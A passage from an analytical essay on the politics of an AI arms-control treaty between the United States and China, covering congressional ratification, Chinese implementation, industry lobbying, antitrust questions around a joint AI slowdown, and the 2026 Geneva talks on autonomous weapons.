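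Kreps and colleagues expect growing polarisation to push Democratic presidents in particular towards executive agreements. A president can make these quickly, but a successor can abandon them just as quickly, as Donald Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Domestic orders are also vulnerable. Trump revoked President Joe Biden's 2023 order on reporting large training runs on his first day back in office in January 2025.

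The most important limits in an executive agreement on AI might also lack legal force. A 1961 law bars a president from limiting American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. Lawyers could argue about whether a training run counts as an armament, but either way a president would probably need legislation to stop private companies from training large models.

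Nixon took a middle course between a treaty and acting without Congress when he submitted the part of SALT I that limited offensive missiles to both houses. The Senate approved it 88–2 and the House 329–7. A similar AI agreement would need only a majority in each house, although most bills also need 60 Senate votes to end debate. A treaty needs 67 votes when every senator is present.

Political declarations can work when both governments already want the same thing. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea. Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar cuts eight days later. The cuts required no Senate vote, and the two leaders agreed on no inspections. But both men feared that the collapsing Soviet Union might lose control of these weapons. American officials also later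 accused Russia of not keeping all its promises.

Parallel laws in the United States and China would be more durable than a treaty. Congress could require licences for very large training runs once China had a matching rule, and a president who disliked the law would have to persuade Congress to repeal it. A president can withdraw from a treaty alone, even though joining it may require the votes of 67 senators. The Senate approved the ABM and INF treaties almost unanimously, and presidents later left both without its consent. In 2023 Congress passed a law to stop presidents from leaving NATO on their own. It could do the same for an AI treaty, though no court has tested whether Congress can bind a president this way.

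### Where Congress stood on AI agreements in 2026

The clearest support for an AI agreement with China came from Democrats. On 23 September 2026, the day before Xi Jinping's visit to the White House, Maria Cantwell and 16 other senators wrote to Trump. They asked for a formal agreement on developing, testing and using frontier models, with technology to verify it (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*). *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (IANS, 2026) reports that all 17 were Democrats and that they also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development.

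The same day, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who usually votes with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, presented a bill to ban superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. That department would work with the State Department to seek international bans. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for a more modest agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". That week, Trump told the United Nations he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

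US senators clashed over Trump's dealings with Xi, including on AI, after the two leaders' summit (IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash*, 2026). Many Republicans had expected Trump to pressure Xi, according to ABC News' *Trump-Xi takeaways* (2026), which suggests they might distrust an agreement even from their own president.

The parties agree much more about competing with China. In November 2025, Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a nonbinding resolution on preserving American dominance in AI. Coons said that American prosperity and safety rested on "our ability to win the AI race" (Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America’s artificial intelligence dominance*, 2025). The resolution also backed keeping the most advanced chips from China (Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits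 on AI chip sales to China*, 2025).

In April 2026 Coons and the Republican Pete Ricketts led a broader resolution on the threat from China, whose goals included keeping the U.S. lead in AI, according to *Senators Coons, Ricketts, 14 colleagues introduce bipartisan resolution highlighting Chinese threat* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026). The sponsors listed in the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 716* (2026) range from Patty Murray, a liberal Democrat, to Ted Cruz, a conservative Republican. A senator can want both to lead in AI and to limit it, but these resolutions show that leading is the aim that attracts both parties.

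Concern about AI itself also crosses party lines. Responsible Statecraft describes worry about existential risk both on the left and among Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon. The Republican senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have proposed restrictions on using AI in fields such as medicine and banking. When that article appeared, Sanders was the only prominent politician calling for serious international cooperation. By late September many others had joined him, nearly all of them Democrats.

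AI in general is therefore not yet a partisan issue in the United States, but international limits on it are becoming one. The evidence is still limited, because Congress has not voted on an AI treaty and senators risk little politically by signing a letter to a president of the other party. Some Republicans might support a deal that Trump made. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, called in September for an "enforceable, verifiable" agreement between Trump and Xi, though he did not endorse the Sanders–Casar ban.

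In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress (Miller, 2026, in *Balance of power latest*). *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (PBS News, 2026) attributes the result to voters' frustration with Trump, so it gave Democrats little mandate for an AI treaty. From January 2027 they will be able to hold hearings and schedule votes, but they can't make Trump negotiate a treaty, and they will need many Republican votes to approve one.

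Timing could matter more than the new majority. If talks opened in January 2027 and took two and a half years, as SALT I did, they would end in mid-2029, after Trump's term. A Democratic successor, as a dove, might then have to offer senators more concessions than Trump would have needed for the same terms. It would help if Trump had signed the treaty before leaving office, because a treaty can keep its support when the presidency changes hands. George H. W. Bush signed START II in 1993, and the Senate approved it by 87–4 three years later, under Clinton.

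### Approval and implementation in China

China has no opposition party that could gain by defeating a treaty. The standing committee of its legislature, which ratifies treaties, follows the Communist Party's leaders. Xi can therefore accept more deals than an American president can. But Putnam points out that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship are less credible than those from a democracy when they claim that domestic pressure prevents a concession.

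Ratification is not automatic in China either. China signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 but has never ratified it. Party leaders could have arranged approval at any time, so the delay is their choice, perhaps because they are waiting for the United States to ratify first.

Powerful institutions can also constrain a government without holding votes in a legislature. Putnam's example is Japan in 1930, where the armed forces had a special role in approving a naval treaty. The Chinese military might similarly insist that a compute cap exempt its projects. Among civilian agencies, the cyberspace regulator cares about political content, while the industry and science ministries want Chinese AI to advance. Each could weaken a commitment by narrowing a definition or adding an exemption when officials write the detailed rules.

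Local governments might do more damage, because data centres and successful AI companies bring them investment and prestige. Bitcoin mining in China is a useful comparison because it also fills large buildings with specialised chips. Several provinces had welcomed miners for years before the central government banned mining in 2021. China's recorded share of the world total then fell within months from the largest of any country to almost nothing. But researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that by early 2022 about a fifth of the world's mining was in China again, mostly in secret.

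Large training runs are harder to hide than bitcoin mining because they need many advanced chips working closely together. A company could still split a forbidden run among several sites and report each part as ordinary commercial work, and a city that had backed the company might not look closely. During China's campaign against air pollution, some local officials similarly under-reported emissions and tampered with monitors. Enforcement improved after the central government sent its own inspection teams.

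An AI treaty with China would work better if it relied on central government inspectors working alongside international ones, rather than on local officials or a regulator independent of the Party. China already supervises its civilian nuclear industry nationally and allows some international inspections. The treaty could also give each government a short period to stop and report a company's violation before the other side may treat it as a deliberate breach. Otherwise, the United States might abandon the treaty over a training run that the Chinese government had never approved.

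## Lobbying by companies and weapons laboratories

Officials and legislators who have to judge a treaty hear most about it from the organisations that would lose the most from it. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A small group will usually organise if each member has a lot at stake, but a large group often won't, even if its members have more at stake in total, because each can leave the work to others and still benefit.

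Suppose an AI limit would be worth $10 to each of 200 million people and would cost each of five companies $200 million. The public would gain $2 billion and the companies would lose $1 billion. Suppose also that a $20 million lobbying campaign would cut the limit's chance of approval by 30 percentage points. The campaign would be worth 0.3 × $200 million = $60 million to each company, so any one of them would pay for all of it. It would cost each citizen only $3 on average, and no single donation of $3 would stop it.

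Olson's argument is better at predicting which groups will organise than which will win. People sometimes campaign for reasons other than money, and a treaty can create a small group of beneficiaries who lobby for it.

Organised groups can influence a treaty through technical testimony, campaign money and control over the experts officials rely on. Companies can also threaten to move abroad. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said his company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then took the remark back within days. This threat is weaker against a treaty, because the company would face the same rules in every member country.

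### Weapons laboratories and the test ban

The American nuclear weapons laboratories lobbied through testimony and expertise. In June 1957 Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, the founders of the Livermore laboratory, told President Dwight Eisenhower that a few more years of testing could produce bombs with almost no fallout. Eisenhower had been considering a halt to tests, and their claim made him hesitate. Later that year he brought independent scientists into the White House, and their advice helped lead to the Geneva talks of 1958.

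The American government was receptive to the laboratories' lobbying. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes a government that disliked depending on nuclear weapons but believed it could not do without them. Supporters of new weapons could simply argue that the United States had to stay ahead, without having to defend the weapons on their merits.

In June 1978, the directors of the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories, Harold Agnew and Roger Batzel, met President Jimmy Carter, who was seeking a complete ban on nuclear tests. They argued that without tests nobody could be sure that ageing weapons would still work. Agnew later claimed that they had changed Carter's mind. Carter did retreat to a ban lasting only a few years, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff had also opposed a permanent one, so Agnew may have exaggerated his influence. Norris Bradbury,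 who had run Los Alamos for 25 years, and two other weapons scientists disagreed with the directors and told Carter that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without nuclear tests.

President Bill Clinton won the laboratories' cooperation by promising about $4.5 billion a year for a programme to maintain weapons through computer simulation and other experiments. But in October 1999, six days before the Senate rejected the test ban, the laboratory directors told senators that they could not guarantee the programme would succeed. By then the laboratories were receiving money meant to make a ban workable, so the directors' caution is more likely to reflect real technical judgement than Teller's promises in 1957, when a ban threatened the laboratories' main work.

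### Drug companies, chemical makers and DuPont

The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and from 1995 governments negotiated a protocol to add some. American drug companies objected to routine visits because inspectors might learn the details of valuable microbes and manufacturing methods. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying it would not catch cheats and would put national security and business secrets at risk.

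Drug companies probably helped to weaken the draft, but there is little evidence that they caused its rejection. Negotiators had already cut back the visits to meet such objections. European drug companies had secrets to protect too, yet European Union governments supported the protocol. The American government also had secrets. In September 2001 journalists revealed American biodefence projects that inspections might have exposed, including work on a model of a Soviet germ bomb.

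Chemical makers, by contrast, supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. The main American trade association worked with negotiators for years, and companies allowed trial inspections at their plants. Few of them made anything the treaty would ban, and they wanted to distance their industry from chemical weapons. The convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay outside it. The association estimated that American companies could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the Senate refused to ratify.

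DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), at first fought limits on these ozone-destroying chemicals. In 1986, a year before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, it began to support international limits. An environmental group's lawsuit had pushed the US government to consider new domestic rules, and DuPont wanted foreign competitors to face the same restrictions. DuPont could also develop substitutes, but these cost more, so customers would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs.

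Scientific evidence also mattered. In early March 1988, DuPont's chief executive still told senators that drastic cuts were unnecessary. Later that month, days after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

| Treaty | What companies feared | What they could gain | Their position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons protocol | Loss of trade secrets | Very little | Opposed routine visits |
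| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspections and paperwork | Continued exports and a better reputation | Supported it |
| Montreal Protocol | Loss of CFC sales | Equal rules for foreign rivals and a market for substitutes | DuPont opposed limits, then supported them |

DuPont's change of mind suggests that companies compare a treaty with the rules they would otherwise face. Suppose a company would lose 10 units if only its own country restricted its product, because foreign rivals would take its customers, and 4 units under a treaty that bound everyone. If *q* is the chance of domestic rules without a treaty, the company's expected loss without one is 10*q*, so it prefers the treaty when *q* is above 0.4. A penalty for staying outside the treaty, or a substitute to sell, lowers this threshold.

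### What AI companies paid for in 2025 and 2026

The largest American campaign against AI regulation began in August 2025 with Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. The network started with about $100 million and wanted light regulation under a single national law that would override state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

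A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

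Companies also lobbied the federal government directly. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same three months (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Brendan Steinhauser, whose group campaigns for AI safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which is an exaggeration given Public First's spending in favour of regulation.

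CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* describes a lobbying campaign of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the chip industry's ability to sell technology to China. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct lobbying by the Semiconductor Industry Association, on whose board he had long served.

### What the spending means for a treaty

Nearly all the election money concerned American domestic law. The spending shows that companies can raise large sums quickly, but not which of them would fight an AI treaty, since there was none to oppose. A campaign against state laws could also affect a treaty indirectly. If companies expect no domestic rules, *q* is close to zero, and they no longer have DuPont's reason to accept international rules.

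Lobbying over chips affects talks with China more directly. If Nvidia persuades Washington to loosen export controls without asking for anything in return, American negotiators will have less to offer Beijing. Nvidia might support a deal that exchanged chips for Chinese safety commitments, because it would gain customers. But it would have reason to oppose a compute cap, which could reduce demand for its chips. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in September Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the idea of a slowdown.

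Campaign donors also got less than they had hoped for. Two committees spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, but she lost to an opponent who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes well-funded groups that struggled to turn spending into victories. According to Stan, even Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

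Olson's argument applies least when many voters care about an issue, as they did about data centres. A treaty's definitions and exemptions attract far less attention, so companies may have more influence over them. Opponents also need only 34 Senate votes to block a treaty.

AI companies may have even more control over expertise than the weapons laboratories had. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) repeats Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's point that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but private companies are driving AI. Officials drafting a cap would depend on those companies for facts about training methods and unreleased models. Defence contractors have also formed partnerships with AI companies, so an exemption for military work would have commercial as well as military supporters. Governments can reduce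 their dependence on AI companies by employing their own specialists, as Eisenhower did, and giving them the legal power to examine models.

### Would a joint slowdown be illegal?

AI companies that agree to slow down together might violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

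On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued the four companies in California, arguing that a slowdown would make their paid subscriptions less valuable. They sought triple damages and a court order to stop the slowdown. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance, and they use his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

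The companies could answer that publicly favouring the same policy does not mean their leaders have agreed to carry it out. But an OpenAI executive confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, so what they discussed could matter. Good intentions may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would endanger the public.

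Lawyers are debating how much the companies need an antitrust waiver. Evan Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considered whether such cooperation fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from regulators.

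The antitrust dispute matters less for a treaty than for a private pact. American law generally lets companies ask the government to restrict their whole industry, even if they hope to benefit. The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). If Congress passed a law to carry out a treaty, companies wouldn't need an antitrust waiver to obey it. They might still want a waiver before the law passed, so that they could compare confidential test results and recommend a limit together. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposed principles for legislation.

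### Rules that keep rivals out

Some critics worry that large AI companies want limits because limits would hurt smaller competitors. The Trump administration called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", business slang for building barriers against rivals (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it.

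The worry has a sound economic basis. If complying with a treaty costs every developer $50 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion spends 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while one with revenue of $100 million spends half. But not every limit favours large companies.

| Rule | Leading companies with closed models | Smaller rivals and open models |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the largest training runs | Restricts them first | Little effect until they reach the cap |
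| Expensive licence for every capable model | They can afford it | Could drive them out |
| Ban on publishing model weights | Little effect | Ends open release |
| Freeze at each developer's present level | Protects their lead | Stops them catching up |

A ban on publishing weights would also affect the talks with China. Because a Chinese company makes the leading open-weight model, Beijing could see the ban as a way to help American companies. Safety is still a real reason for the ban, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

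A limit isn't harmful just because a company supports it for profit. DuPont expected to profit from the ozone treaty, which has worked well. Negotiators can remove some of the advantage a limit gives large companies by exempting small developers and having governments pay for inspections. Companies that want a limit mainly for safety should accept those changes, while those that want to keep rivals out would have reason to resist them.

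## The autonomous weapons talks as a test

Most of the treaties discussed so far limited nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The longest-running intergovernmental talks on limiting AI concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks reached a decision in November 2026, so we can check which obstacles appear when the subject is AI.

The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause needless suffering or can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. Most of its rules are in five protocols, each covering one kind of weapon. They include the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, and the newest dates from 2003. The convention has 128 parties, among them the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel.

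Informal talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts, open to every party, took over in 2017. In 2021 the group could not agree on any recommendations, which Acheson (2021), in *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 9*, blamed on "the tyranny of consensus". In 2023 the parties gave the group a mandate to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" by 2026 (United Nations, 2025). This meant drafting the contents of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty or only guidelines.

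### A veto over rules for other countries

CCW parties decide by consensus, so in practice a proposal fails if any state objects. If each of the 128 parties independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that nobody would object would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. Real governments don't decide independently, and most of those with little at stake stay silent, so the outcome usually depends on a few determined states.

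A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, and it can enter into force once 20 have done so. A government that dislikes a protocol could therefore let the others adopt it without joining. But it may prefer to block it, because a widely accepted ban would make the government's weapons harder to defend in public and harder to sell.

### What the experts agreed in September

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) identified two main disputes, over how to define these weapons and how to ensure human control over them.

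Critics objected to the word "lethal" in the definition because killing is an effect of a weapon rather than a feature of its design, and because autonomous weapons can also injure people or destroy objects. In 2025 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed keeping the word but covering any system able to kill, even when an army used it only against equipment, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. By December the draft in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described weapons combined with technology "that can identify, select, and engage a target" on their own.

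On the last day, In den Bosch read out the group's understanding of the definition, according to a United Nations transcript. Whether a system counts depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A drone that an operator normally controls would count if it could also choose its own targets. If officers pick out a particular tank formation and fire a missile at it, people have chosen the targets. But a drone sent to attack any tank it finds in an area is choosing its own targets, so the definition covers it.

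The United States praised this definition as flexible and clear, and Russia joined the consensus. Both could easily accept a broad definition because no prohibition depended on it yet.

Human control was harder to agree on. During the final session, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked delegates to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control", and to keep a clause allowing only a person to change a weapon's target. Delegates later described the agreed wording as "control and human judgment", and France listed limits on systems changing their own mission among the elements missing from the text.

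The United States and Russia had removed several safeguards from the draft, according to a Washington Post report summarised in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). The newspaper relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. InternetUA's *РФ і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026) gives more detail from the same report. Over about 15 hours, the two delegations, with around ten lawyers each, proposed changes faster than smaller delegations could follow. The group dropped requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably, that states take ethics into account, and that a person check AI-selected targets before a strike. Austria partly confirmed this the following week, when it complained, without naming them, that "a few delegations" had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

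The table shows what governments said at that later meeting, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

| Government | What it welcomed | What it wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The definition, and the text on control and human judgment | Several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, with voluntary exchanges |
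| Russia | The consensus report | More discussion, with no new prohibitions; each state would choose its own form of human control |
| China | The consensus report | Further development of rules, under a mandate acceptable to all |
| India | The agreed elements, as a "carefully balanced foundation" | Continued deliberation, nothing that stigmatises the technology, and no parallel talks elsewhere |
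| Austria | The common understanding, though it fell below expectations | Immediate negotiations on a protocol |

China's position is the hardest to interpret. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed banning only weapons that combined five features, including that nobody could stop them once they had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support this ban and still build autonomous drones.

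### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The parties met from 16 to 21 November at a review conference to decide what to do with the experts' text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The United States wanted five years to develop non-binding guidelines, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026).

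*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the draft wording through the week of talks. Løvold clearly favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but gives a specific account of the sequence of drafts.

| Time | Proposed task for 2027 and 2028 |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
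| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The experts will finish drafting the text before the parties decide whether it will be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

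The original proposal would not have guaranteed a treaty either, because Russia or the United States could still have vetoed the final text in 2028. But the majority lost an agreed aim, so opponents can spend the next two years arguing about whether the group should write rules at all.

### Votes without a veto

No state can veto a resolution in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on disarmament don't bind governments. Its First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

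| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request | Opponents included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on governments' views | Russia, India |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York | Russia, North Korea |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completing the experts' text "with a view to future negotiation" | United States, Russia |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on an instrument | United States, Russia, Israel |

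The wording of the 2025 request comes from Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, and the 2026 count comes from Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Support hardly changed as the request went from asking for a report to asking for negotiations. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 but against in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office.

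States can vote for negotiations on "an instrument" without promising to accept a treaty. During the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, far fewer than the 163 that had voted for the resolution three weeks earlier.

In December 2024 the full Assembly also adopted a resolution on military AI more generally, affirming that international law applies to it. The vote was 159 to 2, with five abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against.

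In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed its declaration, a list of 20 non-binding principles that included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China did not sign, though the United States had joined about 60 countries in endorsing a similar document in Seoul in 2024. Fear that others would cheat on a binding limit can't explain these refusals, because the declaration contained no such limit.

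### Which obstacles blocked the mandate?

The main objectors to rules on autonomous weapons did not say that the rules would be impossible to verify. In September, Russia told the other parties that existing law already covered these weapons, that it saw no convincing case for more restrictions, and that the weapons could reduce harm in war. Perfect monitoring would not resolve any of these objections. The United States also asked for more work on existing law rather than better inspections.

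Türkiye, which opposed a binding instrument, came closest to raising verification when it insisted that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Verification would be very difficult, because whether a drone needs human approval may depend on software that its owner can change in minutes, and inspectors who read the code would learn military secrets. The objectors did not need to argue this while they opposed having a rule at all, but they might well do so if the drafting produces a real prohibition.

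Lack of political will best explains the result. Most governments were willing to negotiate, but two that could block the decision were not. American policy was also unsettled. In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise its rules on autonomous weapons within 90 days, but it had not published the revised rules by late September. The administration had little reason to accept international rules before it had finished its own.

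Hostility between rivals explains much less, because the United States and Russia resisted the same clauses. Both expected to lose more from restrictions than Austria or Panama would. The Post reported that American forces had used an Anthropic chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. A requirement that a person check every such target could have slowed those forces down, but it would not have affected a country without such systems.

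Issue linkage delayed the talks. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) describes how Russia would accept the agendas of two other CCW meetings only if there were limits on when observers could speak. The European Union, an observer, had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Both meetings ended without an agenda, and Russia then blocked the review conference's agenda on its first day. Delegates still reached the topic of autonomous weapons that week but failed to agree on a binding mandate, so the dispute over observers was not decisive.

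Some evidence suggests that the majority misjudged what Russia would accept. On Friday night, delegates gave up the binding protocol, hoping to keep negotiations, but the head of the Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept any "negotiations". If so, those concessions could not have won Russia's agreement. The lack of instructions might also have been a bargaining tactic, since a delegate who claims to have no authority can wait for better offers.

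Everyone agreed that the technology was changing quickly. Austria said that there was no more time to lose, while India and the United States wanted further discussion so that any text could keep up. The experts defined the weapons by their capability, which avoided tying the text to one design. The delay still mattered, because armies adopted AI-assisted targeting during the talks and now have more to give up.

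The public record of the talks shows little sign of commitment problems, ratification fights or company lobbying. This is only weak evidence that they would not matter, because there was no treaty to sign or ratify and the hardest bargaining took place in private.

### The landmine route

A majority blocked by a veto in one forum can negotiate in another. In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed only to partial limits on anti-personnel mines. That October Canada invited willing governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty banning them completely. At the final talks in Oslo, a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when it could not get them. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty, and it entered into force 15 months later.

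Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaty also had some influence on countries that hadn't joined. In 2014 the United States said it would follow the main rules everywhere except Korea. But later presidents changed that policy more than once, and the United States sent mines to Ukraine in 2024.

But Russia, China and India never joined either, and the treaty eventually lost members because Russia had stayed out. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave after Russia had used mines on a large scale in Ukraine, and all five were out by late February 2026.

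The head of the Norwegian Red Cross has urged governments to prepare a similar process for autonomous weapons. Even some supporters of negotiations disagree. South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, warned in September that moving the talks elsewhere could deepen divisions. It valued a forum that included states with different military capabilities.

Invented numbers can illustrate the choice between a strict ban that only some states accept and a weak protocol that every state joins. Suppose the states ready to accept the ban would otherwise field 30% of the world's autonomous weapons, and the ban would prevent 80% of those, or 24% of the total. The weak protocol would have to prevent more than 24% to do better, and a protocol that Russia or the United States vetoes prevents none.

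The calculation favours leaving if the major powers will never accept meaningful rules, but it doesn't account for where the remaining weapons are. A country bordering a heavily armed outsider may refuse to join a separate treaty, or may withdraw when it feels threatened, as Russia's neighbours did. Autonomous weapons are also likely to matter more to modern armies than anti-personnel mines did in 1997, so outsiders would probably feel less pressure to follow the ban. A separate treaty would work best for uses with little military value, such as targeting people by age or ethnicity.

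### The test ban's 44 gatekeepers

In 1996, India blocked consensus on the nuclear test ban treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the text that supporters had accepted still let India stop the treaty from entering into force.

The 44 states that must ratify the treaty had all taken part in the talks and had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, Russia and China wanted to be sure that the treaty would also bind India, Pakistan and Israel. The requirement protected each state from giving up tests while a potential rival continued them, but it also gave each of the 44 a veto. Eight of them have never ratified and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, so nine states now keep the treaty from entering into force.

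Negotiators can avoid such a deadlock without giving up the protection entirely. The 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone set demanding conditions for entry into force but let each state waive them and be bound early. Most did, so the treaty took effect among them years before the last countries joined.

### How a US-China deal would differ

A treaty on frontier AI between the United States and China would involve far fewer vetoes. If each of the two governments had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance of agreement would be 98%, compared with 28% for 128 governments. But if each had only a 50% chance, the chance of agreement would be 25%, so removing other countries from the talks helps only if Washington and Beijing want a deal.

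The two governments could also choose a narrower subject. They reached their understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions two days before the CCW conference ended without a binding mandate. Because the understanding was private, the two presidents could decide what "involved" meant, whereas the delegates in Geneva were arguing over legal text.

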